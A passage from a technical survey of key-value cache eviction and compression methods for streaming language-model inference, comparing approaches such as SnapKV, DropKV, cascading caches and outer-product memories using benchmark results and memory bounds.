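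The missing sink tokens complicate the comparison between models, since Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues call the effect of losing them catastrophic. In the longest prompts of the third experiment, the models processed more than 1,400 tokens after the first token had left the cache. Llama and the Qwen models may have failed partly because their processing had become unstable, not only because they relay information poorly. Keeping four sink tokens would have removed this doubt.

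DeLise and Cromelin also note that a wrong answer does not prove the trace is gone, because the cached states may contain information that the model can't use for this question. A correct answer also doesn't show which states carried the code. To find out, researchers would have to alter individual keys and values in the cache and see when the answer changes.

### Why StreamEval found no trace

In StreamEval, Xiao and colleagues found no correct answers once the line in question had left the cache. DeLise and Cromelin's results largely agree with this for models trained with full attention. StreamEval used one such model, a variant of Llama 2, and another, Llama 3.1, was near chance in the hardest region of DeLise and Cromelin's third experiment. The success of Mistral and Muse Glimmer still needs explaining.

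Distance is the only one of the possible causes that DeLise and Cromelin varied systematically within one set-up. It clearly matters, since Llama's score fell from 79 percent at offset +2 to 56 percent at +10, but it can't explain the whole difference. In StreamEval, the closest answer with a score of zero was about 256 tokens beyond the recent window, which is also the largest offset in the third experiment. That distance was a much smaller fraction of the window in StreamEval.

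The amount to remember may matter more. DeLise and Cromelin's prompts contain one conspicuous code, which the instruction in the third experiment mentions in advance. In StreamEval, every line has the same format, and nothing indicates which one the next question will be about. At that nearest zero, at least 11 complete lines lay between the edge of the window and the answer. A five-digit number takes about 16 bits to store, so the cached states would need to hold some 170 bits for those lines, not counting the labels, whereas choosing among four codes takes two bits. Neither study varied the number of facts while keeping everything else the same, so this explanation is untested.

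The answer format is another untested difference, because DeLise and Cromelin did not have the models write out their answers. A faint trace may be enough to pick the right code out of four but not to produce the complete number that StreamEval requires. The experiments by Cao and colleagues suggest that a multiple-choice format isn't enough on its own, because their model also chose among four options and was at chance when the answer was two cache lengths back. However, they used a different model and a greater distance than the third experiment did.

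Training may best explain the differences in accuracy between the models. Mistral uses sliding windows in all its layers and Muse Glimmer uses them in most, while Llama 3.1 and the tested Qwen models use none. All five models had the same tasks and scoring, so the differences must come from the models themselves or from how the missing sinks affect them. But the models also differ in size, training data and numerical precision, and Muse Glimmer is by far the largest. DeLise and Cromelin propose training models with the same architecture and data, some of them with a rolling cache and tasks that require information to cross its edge, but they have not run that experiment.

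## Choosing which older tokens to keep before the question is known

In models trained with full attention, relay preserves little of what leaves the cache. A more direct remedy is to keep some of the older tokens. A cache of 2,048 entries could hold 4 sink tokens, the latest 1,020 tokens and 1,024 older ones from anywhere in the stream. It uses the same amount of memory as a 4+2044 cache, but its recent window is half as long. Text from 1,500 tokens back, which the 4+2044 cache always holds, stays in the mixed cache only if the selection rule keeps it.

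*Random Attention* (2026) describes the general procedure. Each attention head has a budget of $K$ entries plus a small buffer for the $r$ most recent tokens. After every $r$ new tokens, the system scores each entry outside the buffer, keeps the $K$ highest-scoring entries and evicts the rest. It usually does this separately for each head, so a token evicted from one head can remain in another. Methods differ mainly in how they compute the score.

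The system must choose which tokens to keep before it knows what the user will ask, and how well it can choose depends on the text. Suppose a server log of a million tokens contains 30 error messages of 30 tokens each. All of them fit in a 1,024-token cache, so a rule that recognises errors could keep everything a user is likely to ask about. But if the stream is a million tokens of random numbers, and the user is equally likely to ask about any of them, the cache holds only about 0.1 percent of the list, and no rule can make the model answer correctly much more often than that. StreamEval is closer to the random list, because its lines all look alike.

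### Accumulated attention

H2O, a method from 2023, keeps the tokens that have received the most attention so far, along with some recent ones. If $a_{t'i}$ is the attention weight that token $t'$ gives to token $i$, the score at step $t$ is

$$s_i=\sum_{t'=i}^{t}a_{t'i}$$

The system updates this sum as the model generates text and evicts the tokens with the lowest totals.

Summing attention weights favours old tokens, because they have had more time to collect attention. For example, a token with an average weight of 0.0001 over 9,900 steps has a total of 0.99, while one with an average of 0.005 over the last 100 steps has only 0.5. The second token is evicted first, even though it currently gets far more attention. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *How Query Visibility Changes KV-Cache Compression Rankings*, suspect that the highest totals mostly belong to the sink tokens at the start, in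 which case H2O would keep much the same tokens as the sink-and-window cache but need more computation.

They could not confirm this, because H2O needs explicit attention weights, so it has to run on different attention software from the other methods they compared. On Qwen2.5-7B, switching to that software lowered the full-cache score from 0.897 to 0.611 through rounding differences alone. That drop is larger than H2O's measured deficit, so they make no claim about H2O's rank.

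H2O also cannot identify a fact that will be needed for the first time later. If a user mentions a door code and then talks about other things for an hour, few later tokens attend to the code. Its attention total stays low, so H2O evicts it, even if the user will ask for it the next day.

### Attention from the end of the prompt

SnapKV, from 2024, makes its selection once, after the model has read the whole prompt. It counts only the attention from the last $m$ tokens of the prompt:

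$$s_i=\sum_{t'=t-m+1}^{t}a_{t'i}$$

It then smooths the scores over neighbouring positions, so it tends to keep whole phrases instead of isolated tokens. Published tests have used values of $m$ from 8 to 64.

The method assumes that the end of the prompt attends to the same tokens as the answer will. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Lookahead Q-Cache* on summaries of government reports. They used eight-token windows at different positions to select 1,024 entries each, and compared each selection with the entries selected using the whole answer. Windows near the end of the prompt gave a closer match than earlier ones, but the match improved sharply once the window included one or two tokens of the answer.

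Their method therefore has the model draft up to eight tokens of an answer with a small cache, then uses the draft's queries to select entries from the full cache. Even a poor draft helps. With 128 cache entries on Llama-3.1-8B, the average LongBench score was 34.1 for H2O, 34.7 for SnapKV and 38.7 for the version that combines the draft with the end of the prompt.

Newer methods develop this idea. *DeferKV* (2026) postpones eviction until the model has produced the first real query of its answer, and reports relative gains of up to 8 percent on RULER. *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) samples several short continuations and averages over them. With a budget of 128 on Mistral-7B, this raised the RULER score at 16,000 tokens from 45.2 to 51.1, but processing took 1.5 to 2.8 times as long as with an earlier method.

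All of these methods work better the closer they get to the answer, so they need the question first. They also need the complete cache until the model has read the whole prompt, which never happens on an endless stream.

### The change in the output

Attention weights alone don't show how much a token matters, because its effect also depends on its value vector. If the system deletes a token with weight $p_j$, the head's output changes from $o$ to $(o-p_jv_j)/(1-p_j)$. The difference is

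$$\Delta_j=\frac{p_j}{1-p_j}\,(o-v_j)$$

*DropKV* (Zhang, Gurses and colleagues, 2026) bases its score on the length of this difference. Suppose two tokens each get 5 percent of a head's attention. Deleting the first changes nothing if its value equals the current output, while deleting the second moves the output by $0.05/0.95\times 10\approx 0.53$ if its value lies at a distance of 10 from the output. SnapKV would treat the two tokens alike, but DropKV would evict the first. The formula also protects sink tokens without a special rule, even if their value vectors are close to zero, because an attention weight of 0.95 multiplies the distance by $0.95/0.05=19$.

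Like SnapKV, DropKV selects tokens once, after the model has read the prompt. It scores each token by adding up the squared changes for the last eight queries, smooths these scores across neighbouring positions and evicts the tokens with the lowest scores. Scoring tokens one at a time ignores the fact that the effects of several deletions can partly cancel, but finding the best set to delete is NP-hard. In trials on sets small enough for Zhang and colleagues to check every combination, the total change was typically at most 1.16 times the smallest possible.

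The method was tested on 11 RULER tasks with texts of 128,000 tokens and a cache holding 5 percent of the tokens, or about 6,500 entries. KeyDiff, one of the methods compared, keeps the tokens whose keys differ most from the average key, without using attention.

| Llama-3.1-8B, percent | Number among repeated sentences | Long identifier in essays | Number among other needles | Most frequent words | Average of 11 tasks |
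|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 100 | 99.6 | 88.2 | 61.9 | 84.8 |
| DropKV | 100 | 89.6 | 86.2 | 49.7 | 82.0 |
| SnapKV | 100 | 71.4 | 76.2 | 52.5 | 79.6 |
| KeyDiff | 100 | 16.6 | 0 | 26.6 | 57.9 |
| Sink-and-window | 4.4 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 73.4 | 17.0 |

On the needle tasks, the sink-and-window cache scored between 4.2 and 5.6 percent, close to the 5 percent that $w/N$ predicts for randomly placed facts. On the word-counting task, it did better than the full cache, which confirms that this task doesn't need distant text.

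DropKV's largest gain over SnapKV was on long identifiers. This is plausible, since an identifier takes up many tokens and losing one of them can make the answer wrong. But both methods choose which tokens to keep using the last eight queries, and in RULER these come from the question, which follows the text. The high scores therefore show how well the methods find relevant tokens when the question is already available.

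### The cascading cache

The cascading cache works on a stream without waiting for its end. It spreads a fixed number of entries over a longer stretch of text, densely near the newest token and more thinly further back. Willette, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Exponential Context Extension via Cascading KV Cache*, keep the sink tokens and divide the rest of the cache into $N$ sub-caches of equal size. They also track a running average $\mu$ of the attention each token receives. After each step, they replace $\mu$ with $\gamma\mu+(1-\gamma)s$, where $s$ is the attention the token received in that step. They set $\gamma=0.9999$, so the influence of past attention halves about every 6,900 steps.

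When a new token arrives, the system goes through these steps:

1. The new token enters the first sub-cache, which accepts everything. If that sub-cache is full, its oldest token leaves.
2. The second sub-cache accepts every second token that leaves the first. It also accepts tokens while it still has room.
3. If the second sub-cache is not accepting, the system compares the departing token with the newest one in the second sub-cache. The token with the higher average attention gets the place, and the system evicts the other.
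4. When a full second sub-cache accepts a token, its own oldest token leaves and goes through the same procedure at the third, and so on. A token that leaves the last sub-cache is gone.

Each sub-cache thus accepts half of what leaves the one before it and covers twice as much text. A total of $|C|$ entries spans

$$\frac{|C|}{N}\,(1+2+4+\dots+2^{N-1})=\frac{|C|}{N}\,(2^N-1)\ \text{tokens}$$

An earlier version of the work, *Training-Free Exponential Extension of Sliding Window Context with Cascading KV Cache* (Willete, Lee and colleagues, 2024), gives an example in which four sub-caches with 2,048 entries in total span 7,680 tokens.

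| Sub-cache | Entries | Share of tokens kept | Distance from the newest token |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 512 | all | up to 512 |
| Second | 512 | 1 in 2 | 512 to 1,536 |
| Third | 512 | 1 in 4 | 1,536 to 3,584 |
| Fourth | 512 | 1 in 8 | 3,584 to 7,680 |

A sink-and-window cache of the same size holds every token up to a distance of 2,048 and none beyond that. The cascade holds only a quarter of the tokens at a distance of 2,000, but it still has some from 7,000 tokens back. The system numbers positions as StreamingLLM does.

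The longer span helps little without the comparison in step 3. On one book, with 2,048 cache entries, the cascade without this comparison had a perplexity of 8.03, the same as StreamingLLM, while the full method reached 7.88. A rule that keeps every eighth token regardless of content breaks up most phrases and numbers.

Willette and colleagues tested retrieval by hiding a five-digit passkey in random English words. They used eight sub-caches and up to a million tokens of text, with 20 trials for each combination of text length and passkey location. With a cache of 65,000 entries, StreamingLLM fell to nearly random accuracy once the text was twice as long as the cache. At a million tokens, 16 times the cache size, the cascade was still better than chance and led StreamingLLM by 24 percentage points. With 32,000 entries, its lead at a million tokens was 18 points.

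The score counts each digit separately, so random guessing gives 10 percent. If StreamingLLM scored 10 percent or slightly more, the cascade got between a third and two fifths of the digits right, and it recovered the complete passkey at most that often. With 100 passkeys at each length, the standard error of each score is at most five points, so the cascade's lead over StreamingLLM is too large to be chance.

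This result is stronger evidence for streaming than most, because the system had to choose which tokens to keep long before the model read the question. With eight sub-caches of 8,192 entries, the older half of a million-token text lies in a region where the cascade keeps about one token in 64. Keeping tokens at regular intervals would have destroyed nearly every passkey there. Selecting them by attention score probably saved some passkeys. A number is easy to single out in a stream of ordinary words, so a test with thousands of similar numbers would be much harder.

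Perplexity hardly registers the difference. On books longer than 65,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B had a perplexity of 7.61 with StreamingLLM and 7.60 with the cascade.

More sub-caches lengthen the span but shrink the part that keeps every token. In a further test with 4,000 entries, passkey accuracy rose with the number of sub-caches up to eight and then fell.

### Random selection instead of a cut-off

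When scores fluctuate, a rule that always keeps the $K$ highest-scoring entries can permanently discard a token that ranks just below the cut-off once, even if it ranked well before and would have done so again. *Forget Without Compromise* (Duong, Le and colleagues, 2026) proposes Nexus Sampling, which randomly selects blocks of 32 tokens to keep, favouring those with higher scores. In the basic form of the draw, each block with weight $w_j$ gets a random number $u_j$ between 0 and 1, and the system keeps the $K$ blocks with the highest values of $u_j^{1/w_j}$.

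The weight is the average attention from the last 16 queries, plus a term for blocks that several queries attend to together. The second term should keep tokens that connect pieces of information but never dominate any single query's attention.

Over $E$ evictions, the chances that block $j$ survives are

$$S_j^{\text{top-}K}=\prod_{e=1}^{E}\mathbf 1\big[w_j^{(e)}\ge w_{(K)}^{(e)}\big],\qquad S_j^{\text{random}}=\prod_{e=1}^{E}q_j^{(e)}$$

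Here $w_{(K)}^{(e)}$ is the $K$th-highest weight at eviction $e$. The bracketed term is 1 if the block reaches this cut-off and 0 if not, so a single miss makes the first product zero. In the second product, $q_j^{(e)}$ is the chance that the draw includes the block. It is above zero whenever the weight is, so the product never reaches exactly zero. But it can become very small:

| Chance of surviving one eviction | After 10 evictions | After 100 | After 1,000 |
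|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

If the system evicts one block for each new one, 100 evictions take only 3,200 tokens. A block would need a 99.998 percent chance of surviving each eviction to have an even chance of lasting through a million tokens. Duong and colleagues write that a block's probability of survival stays bounded away from zero as long as the weights do. This holds for a fixed number of evictions, but on an endless stream the probability of surviving them all tends to zero unless the chance of surviving each one approaches one fast enough.

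Random selection also differs less from top-$K$ selection than the formulas suggest, because survival probabilities can multiply under top-$K$ too. If a block's score fluctuates at random and clears the cut-off 95 percent of the time, its chance of surviving 100 evictions under top-$K$ is $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6 percent. Random selection helps such a block only if it keeps the block with a probability above 0.95 at each eviction. It can also lose a block that always clears the cut-off, which top-$K$ would never do.

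Duong and colleagues tested Nexus Sampling on RULER at lengths from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens, with the cache limited to 20 percent of its full size. When eviction continued while the model wrote its answer, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 90.2 percent with Nexus Sampling, 71.6 with H2O and 69.3 with MorphKV, another method that ranks tokens by their relation to recent ones. It averaged 93.0 with full attention.

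The results don't show how much of this lead comes from random selection. The ablations vary the score, the block size and the budget, but none replaces the random draw with top-$K$ selection on the same weights. The published method also averages five random values per block, and Duong and colleagues prove that the selection approaches top-$K$ as more values are averaged.

How the budget is divided among attention heads seems to matter more. On Llama-3.1-8B, with eviction only after the prompt, Nexus Sampling averaged 90.0 percent and SnapKV 72.6. When both methods could give more of the budget to heads that spread their attention widely, the scores were 88.9 and 88.5, so nearly all of the lead disappeared. On Qwen3-8B, Nexus Sampling still led by about five points.

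The 16 queries that determine the weights are again the last ones before eviction, which in a RULER prompt belong to the question. The programming test is closer to streaming. A model worked on 50 software problems over many turns, and in one version the cache carried over between turns, so evicted tokens never came back. With eviction throughout, the model solved 8 problems with Nexus Sampling, 9 with MorphKV, 4 with H2O and 12 with its full cache. A difference of one problem out of 50 is not meaningful, so these results show no sign of the large lead seen on RULER.

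### When the question comes after eviction

A test does not reproduce streaming conditions if the prompt already contains the question when the system scores the tokens. The system can keep the few tokens that answer that question and discard those that answer any other, so the test measures how well a method searches a text. In a stream, the method has to decide which tokens may be worth keeping before the question is known.

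Luo and colleagues measured how much knowing the question during selection matters. They ran six published methods on three models with RULER texts of nominally 8,192 tokens, once with the question visible during selection and once with it added afterwards, keeping the texts, models and budgets the same. They compared each method with the best of three simple rules: random eviction, keeping keys of small length, and the sink-and-window cache. With the question hidden, the sink-and-window cache was the best simple rule in 27 of 36 combinations of model, task group and budget. The table gives the average lead over the best simple rule in percentage points, and leaves out H2O because of the software problem.

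| Method | What the score uses | Question hidden | Question in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| KeyDiff | how unusual a token's key is | +17.1 | +18.3 |
| TOVA | attention from the last token | +9.5 | +19.8 |
| AdaKV | SnapKV's score, with a separate budget for each head | −1.8 | +15.4 |
| ExpectedAttention | an estimate of future queries | −5.1 | −2.7 |
| SnapKV | attention from the last 64 tokens | −6.6 | +13.2 |

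SnapKV clearly beats the simple rules when it can see the question, but does worse than they do when it can't. Without the question, the last 64 tokens, which it uses to score the older ones, are just the end of the document and have no special connection to what the user will ask. Luo and colleagues observe that performance drops more for methods whose scores depend more directly on the question, but they treat this as a hypothesis because it rests on only six methods.

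The effect was clearest for retrieval on Qwen2.5-7B with a tenth of the cache. The model found 99 percent of the facts with its full cache. With the question hidden, it found 66 percent with KeyDiff, 10 percent with the sink-and-window cache and 8 percent with SnapKV. With the question visible, SnapKV's score rose to 23 percent.

KeyDiff doesn't need the question because it keeps tokens that are unlike the rest, and a hidden fact (a "needle") stands out from repetitive filler. In Zhang and colleagues' results, KeyDiff was perfect when the filler was repeated sentences but retrieved nothing when the filler was other needles. Luo and colleagues expected KeyDiff's lead to shrink on natural text, and on LongBench it did. With three quarters of the cache evicted, KeyDiff scored 5.5 points higher than the simple rules on Llama-3.1-8B and 8.8 points higher on Qwen2.5-7B, though TOVA outscored it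 on Qwen2.5-7B.

### Several questions about the same text

A cache that must serve several questions can't be tailored to just one. *SCBench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests this situation with 931 long texts and about five questions on each. In multi-turn mode, the questions follow one another in a single conversation. In multi-request mode, the system compresses the text first, then uses the compressed cache to answer each question separately.

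The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B with the cache reduced to 1/32 of its full size. String retrieval means finding exact strings in long lists or tracing chains of variables. The global tasks include summarization and learning from many examples.

| Percent | String retrieval, multi-turn | String retrieval, multi-request | Global tasks, multi-turn | Global tasks, multi-request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
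| Full attention | 57.1 | 29.5 | 35.1 | 43.6 |
| SnapKV | 6.1 | 0.3 | 37.9 | 35.7 |
| StreamingLLM | 0.4 | 0.0 | 33.6 | 30.3 |

SnapKV and StreamingLLM preserve most of the model's ability on the global tasks, as one would expect when many parts of a text can serve the same purpose. They preserve almost none of its ability on string retrieval when the question comes after compression. In a direct comparison on questions that require understanding the text, SnapKV scored 19.0 percent when the question was available during compression and 9.7 percent when it was not.

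Li and colleagues explain the failure by looking at attention during one of the retrieval tasks. The model keeps attending to the same few places in the text while it answers one question, then attends to different places for the next. By then the system has evicted tokens that were useless for the first question but may hold the answer to the second.

Better scoring can't solve this task. The text contains 2,500 pairs of random strings, and 1/32 of the cache holds about 78 of them, so a system that doesn't know the question can keep the right pair about 3 percent of the time. If it knew the question, it would need to keep just one pair.

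### Compression designed for unknown questions

Some newer methods choose which cache entries to keep using only the text, so one compressed cache can serve any number of questions. *EchoPress* (2026) calls these methods query-agnostic. A prominent example is KVzip (2025), which has the model read the text and then reproduce it while attending to the full cache. KVzip keeps the entries that get the most attention during this second step, on the theory that whatever the model needs to reconstruct the text should also be enough to answer questions about it. *KV²* (2026) saves time by having the model go over only the tokens that seem most informative.

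With a small cache, this reasoning fails. *Rehearse Everything, Remember Nothing* (2026) measured how many of the entries needed for an answer survive when the cache keeps 5 percent of all entries. When the model reread the whole text to score the entries, only 5.7 to 7.1 percent of the needed ones survived on seven of eight needle tasks, no better than for any other token. If every part of the text matters equally for reconstructing it, the scores can't be higher for the parts that users will ask about. On Qwen3-8B, with RULER texts of 4,000 tokens, changing what the model rereads raised the RULER score by 23.5 points, while a better way of scoring the entries raised it by 13.4.

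*RestoreKV* (2026) reports that KVzip scored 38.2 percent on Qwen3-4B, again at 4,000 tokens with a 5 percent cache. Replacing some of the selected entries with a learned summary of the full cache raised the score to 73.2 percent with the same cache size.

These methods still read the whole text before they evict anything. To use one on a stream, a system would have to compress the text chunk by chunk. If it keeps 5 percent of each 4,096-token chunk, or about 205 entries, a 2,048-entry cache is full after ten chunks (roughly 41,000 tokens). After that, the system has to delete entries it had already selected to make room for each new chunk, still without knowing the question.

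## Compressing discarded tokens into a memory of fixed size

Selection keeps some old tokens whole and loses the rest. A system can instead keep a little of every token by adding each entry that leaves the cache to a fixed-size summary. No such summary can hold an endless stream in full, but it runs out of space much later than the tests so far suggest.

### How many bits a memory needs

Suppose a stream contains $n$ independent items, each with $2^b$ equally likely values. There are then $2^{nb}$ possible streams, while a memory of $M$ bits has only $2^M$ possible states. If two different streams left the memory in the same state, the system would give the same answers about both, and at least one answer would be wrong for one of them. A system that answers every question correctly therefore needs a separate state for every stream:

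$$2^M\ge 2^{nb},\qquad\text{so}\qquad M\ge nb$$

Tolerating errors lowers this requirement but doesn't remove it. By Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, a system that answers a share $p$ of the questions correctly needs at least $n(pb-1)$ bits. For 17-bit items and 50% accuracy, the minimum is 7.5 bits per item.

A 1,024-token cache in Llama-3.1-8B takes 134 million bytes, or about 1.07 billion bits. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits. The cache therefore has room for the exact text of

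$$\frac{1.07\times 10^9}{17}\approx 63\ \text{million tokens}$$

even if the text is random. Ordinary text needs less space, because much of it is predictable. Nadali and colleagues measured an average loss of 2.46 nats per token with a complete cache, which equals about 3.5 bits, and at that rate the limit would be around 300 million tokens. Some of the cache's bits are probably too noisy to use. But even if only 2 of the 16 bits in each number were usable, there would be room for about 8 million random tokens.

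In the needle test by Nadali and colleagues, the same model with a cache of this size failed every trial when the answer was about 8,000 tokens back. The cache has more than enough bits to hold the exact text of 8,000 tokens, which takes about 136,000 bits, or 0.013 percent of the cache. The model fails because the cache uses about a million bits for each token it keeps and none for the tokens it has evicted, apart from whatever traces survive by relay.

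### What the published bounds assume

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, prove a version of the counting bound for any model whose memory of the input has a fixed size. The class includes recurrent networks, and by its definition also a transformer with a sink-and-window cache. The model reads $L$ random tokens from an alphabet of $D$ and must repeat them all. If its memory has $M$ bits, its chance of a perfect copy is less than

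$$\frac{2^M}{D^L}=2^{\,M-L\log_2 D}$$

so every missing bit halves the chance. The bound places no limit on the number of parameters or on computing time. But it applies to random strings and counts a copy with one wrong token as a failure, so a model could be far over the limit and still get most tokens right.

Haris and Onak (2025), in *Compression Barriers in Autoregressive Transformers*, ask instead how much memory a system needs to compute the output of an attention head. They show that it needs on the order of $nd$ bits for $n$ tokens with $d$ dimensions each, so the memory must grow in proportion to the text. Their proof turns attention into a way of sending a message:

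1. Alice has a table of $n\times d$ random bits. She feeds the system $n$ tokens whose values are the rows of the table and whose keys are nearly at right angles to one another.
2. She sends the system's memory to Bob, who wants to know one bit in row $i$.
3. Bob enters a query that points in the direction of key $i$ and is long enough for the softmax to put almost all its weight on that row. The output then shows him the bit.

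Bob can choose any row after Alice has sent the memory, so the memory must contain information about the whole table. This takes on the order of $nd$ bits, by a known theorem.

The result still holds if the system is allowed to be wrong by a constant factor. It also holds when attention is sparse, unless the system knows the pattern of sparsity in advance. However, it covers the worst case, where the keys and values can be anything, and it requires $d$ to be at least some multiple of $\log n$. With the proof's constants, the lemma that supplies the keys requires more than 1,300 dimensions for a million tokens, while a head in Llama-3.1-8B has 128. In a real model, all the keys and values are also determined by the text, which takes only 17 bits per token to store.

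*Towards Tight Bounds for Streaming Attention* (2026) cites results showing that, under other assumptions, approximate attention needs less than linear memory, but it notes a large gap between the best known method and the best known lower bound. *Attention under Bounded Key-Query Similarity* (2026) considers systems that keep a weighted random sample of tokens, chosen before they see the query. If keys have length at most $r_k$ and queries at most $r_q$, the necessary memory grows as $e^{r_kr_q/\sqrt d}$. Typical lengths are 15 to 20, and with $d=128$ the factor is already over 400 million when both lengths are 15. Most texts have fewer tokens than that, so the guarantee is of no practical use. The matching lower bound uses keys that point in all directions equally, whereas real keys lie in a narrow cone, so it doesn't rule out that real models could need much less memory.

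### Adding keys and values to a matrix

The usual way to build a summary of fixed size is the outer-product memory, which stores all key-value pairs on top of one another in a single matrix $A$. Writing a pair adds the product of key and value, and reading multiplies the matrix by a query:

$$A\leftarrow A+k\,v^\top,\qquad q^\top A=\sum_i (q\cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

Querying the matrix returns a mixture of all stored values, each weighted by how well its key matches the query, much as in attention. If keys and values each have $d$ dimensions, the matrix has $d^2$ entries however many key-value pairs it stores.

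Two dimensions are enough to show what goes wrong. Suppose the first pair has the key $(1,0)$ and the value $(10,0)$, and the second has the key $(0,1)$ and the value $(0,10)$. The keys are at right angles, so a query equal to the first key returns exactly $(10,0)$. Now change the second key to $(0.8,0.6)$, which is similar to the first:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}10&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&8\\0&6\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}10&8\\0&6\end{pmatrix}$$

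The same query now returns $(10,8)$, the right value plus 80 percent of the wrong one. A longer query doesn't help, because it scales both parts by the same factor. Softmax attention can separate the two values. With a query of $(20,0)$ the scores are 20 and 16 (leaving out the division by $\sqrt d$), the first pair gets 98 percent of the weight, and the output is about $(9.8,0.2)$.

Linear attention replaces the key-value cache with this kind of memory. It usually passes keys and queries through a function that makes different keys easier to tell apart. Cabannes and colleagues explain that softmax attention can be described the same way, but only with a function whose output has infinitely many dimensions, so the system can't store the resulting matrix and has to keep every key and value.

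Two common ways to limit interference are decay and the delta rule. Decay multiplies the matrix by a number slightly below one at each step, so old pairs fade. The delta rule subtracts what the matrix already returns for the new key from the new value and writes only the difference. In the example, the matrix returns $(8,0)$ for the second key, so the rule writes $(-8,10)$ instead of $(0,10)$. Reading with the second key then gives exactly $(0,10)$, but the older pair is distorted, and reading with the first key gives $(3.6,8)$ instead of $(10,0)$.

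How many pairs fit depends mainly on the dimension. Two random keys of length one have a dot product with an average square of $1/d$. After $N$ writes, the $N-1$ other pairs therefore add an error to the first pair whose square is about $(N-1)/d$ times that of the stored value. Error and value are equally large after roughly $d$ writes. With a decay factor $\lambda$ the old pair also shrinks, and the condition becomes

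$$\frac1d\sum_{m=1}^{N-1}\lambda^{-2m}=1$$

In *Tensor Cache*, Swain, Han and colleagues (2026) measured this point by writing random pairs into a matrix and reading back the oldest. The calculated values agree well with their measurements.

| Dimensions of the head | No decay, calculated | No decay, measured | Decay of 0.995, calculated | Decay of 0.995, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 17 | 20 | 16 | 15 |
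| 32 | 33 | 31 | 29 | 32 |
| 64 | 65 | 79 | 50 | 52 |
| 128 | 129 | 144 | 83 | 84 |

At 16 bits per number, a matrix for a head of 128 dimensions takes as much memory as 64 ordinary cache entries. It can hold about 144 random key-value pairs, though the error in retrieving the oldest value is as large as the value itself. This is well below the counting bound, but the test is also hard. A model that only has to choose the right value from a short list can tolerate a large error, and training can push important keys further apart than random ones.

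### A matrix for evicted entries

Tensor Cache (Swain and colleagues) combines exact attention over a recent window with an outer-product memory for everything older. Each attention head stores this memory in its own matrix. When the oldest key-value pair leaves the window, the system multiplies the matrix by a decay factor and adds the pair's outer product, scaled by a write strength. The model applies the current query to both the window and the matrix, and a gate sets how much the matrix's result counts. The model learns the decay, the write strength and the gate in training. Earlier designs such as Infini-attention write every token into the matrix without waiting for it to leave the window.

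The extra memory is small and constant. In a model with 130 million parameters, peak memory at 32,768 tokens was 0.80 GB, about 0.04 GB more than with a window alone. Generation slowed from about 115 to 80 tokens per second.

Of the three methods, only this one comes with measurements of retrieval by distance. In the main test, the model receives a key and a value, then a gap of filler, then the key again, and must output the value. There are 16 possible values, so guessing is right 6.25 percent of the time. The window holds 12 tokens, and each text contains six of these episodes. A simplified version has longer gaps and only one episode per text.

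| Percent correct | Full cache | Window, with or without sinks | Infini-attention | Tensor Cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap of 24 tokens | 100 | 6 | 39.6 | 100 |
| Gap of 36 | 100 | 6 | 20.6 | 100 |
| Gap of 48 | 100 | 6 | 11.9 | 100 |
| Gap of 128 to 512, one episode | 100 | not tested | 100 | 100 |
| Gap of 1,024, one episode | 100 | not tested | 87.2 | 95.9 |

At a gap of 1,024 tokens, the fact lies about 85 windows back, far beyond the few windows across which layers can relay information, so the matrix must have carried it. The plain window models did no better than chance even at gaps of 24 and 36, although four layers with a window of 12 could in theory relay information over 44 positions.

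These were tiny models with four layers, and Swain and colleagues trained them on this task, separately for each gap. A model trained on gaps of 24 got only 25.4 percent right when the gap was 12. With two pairs per episode, Tensor Cache scored 56.3 percent and the full cache 55.8, so the scores in that version reflect the short training more than memory. None of the tests resembled StreamEval, where thousands of similar lines could be confused with the right one and the model has not been trained on the task.

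The larger model was trained on ordinary web text, but the paper reports only its prediction loss, which is weak evidence of retrieval. At 32,768 tokens, the average loss was 5.14 nats with Tensor Cache, 5.42 with Infini-attention and 5.65 with StreamingLLM. The full cache had the highest loss, 6.00, because the text was 32 times longer than the training length.

### Adding a memory to a model that already exists

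Tensor Cache requires training a model from scratch. IndexMem, from Yang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *IndexMem*, leaves the original model unchanged and trains two small additions. The first is an indexer, which learns to predict which tokens the model will attend to and decides what stays in the cache. The second is a latent memory, one matrix per layer, which takes in the evicted pairs through the same kind of outer-product update. The layer's output becomes

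$$o=o_{\text{cache}}+g(q)\,m(q)$$

where $m(q)$ is what the query reads from the memory and $g(q)$ is a gate between 0 and 1. Training adjusts both so that the sum comes as close as possible to the output of full attention. Yang and colleagues decided against storing the summary as a few artificial tokens in the cache. Placed at the beginning, such tokens tended to become attention sinks.

With IndexMem and 90 percent of the cache evicted, Llama-3.1-8B scored 56.0 percent on RULER texts of 16,000 tokens, compared with 25.6 for SnapKV and 93.4 for the full cache. TOVA, which has no memory for evicted tokens, did slightly better at 59.2. On texts of 4,000 tokens, IndexMem scored highest at 55.2, followed by SnapKV at 43.4. IndexMem's scores reflect the combined effect of its indexer and its memory.

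To separate them, Yang and colleagues ran LongBench with and without the memory and found that the memory helped most when the system evicted more than half of the tokens. Adding the same memory to SnapKV also raised its scores on several tasks. But with only 10 percent of the cache evicted, IndexMem averaged 53.5 on LongBench and the other methods between 43.6 and 43.8. A gap of ten points can hardly come from remembering so few evicted tokens, and some other difference between the runs may have inflated IndexMem's lead at higher compression too.

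The paper shows needle results only as a coloured grid of text length and needle position, for texts of up to 12,500 tokens with half of the cache evicted. With the indexer alone, the model found most needles but missed a few completely. Adding the memory removed most of these misses. Because half of the tokens were still in the cache, the grid doesn't show how far back the memory reaches.

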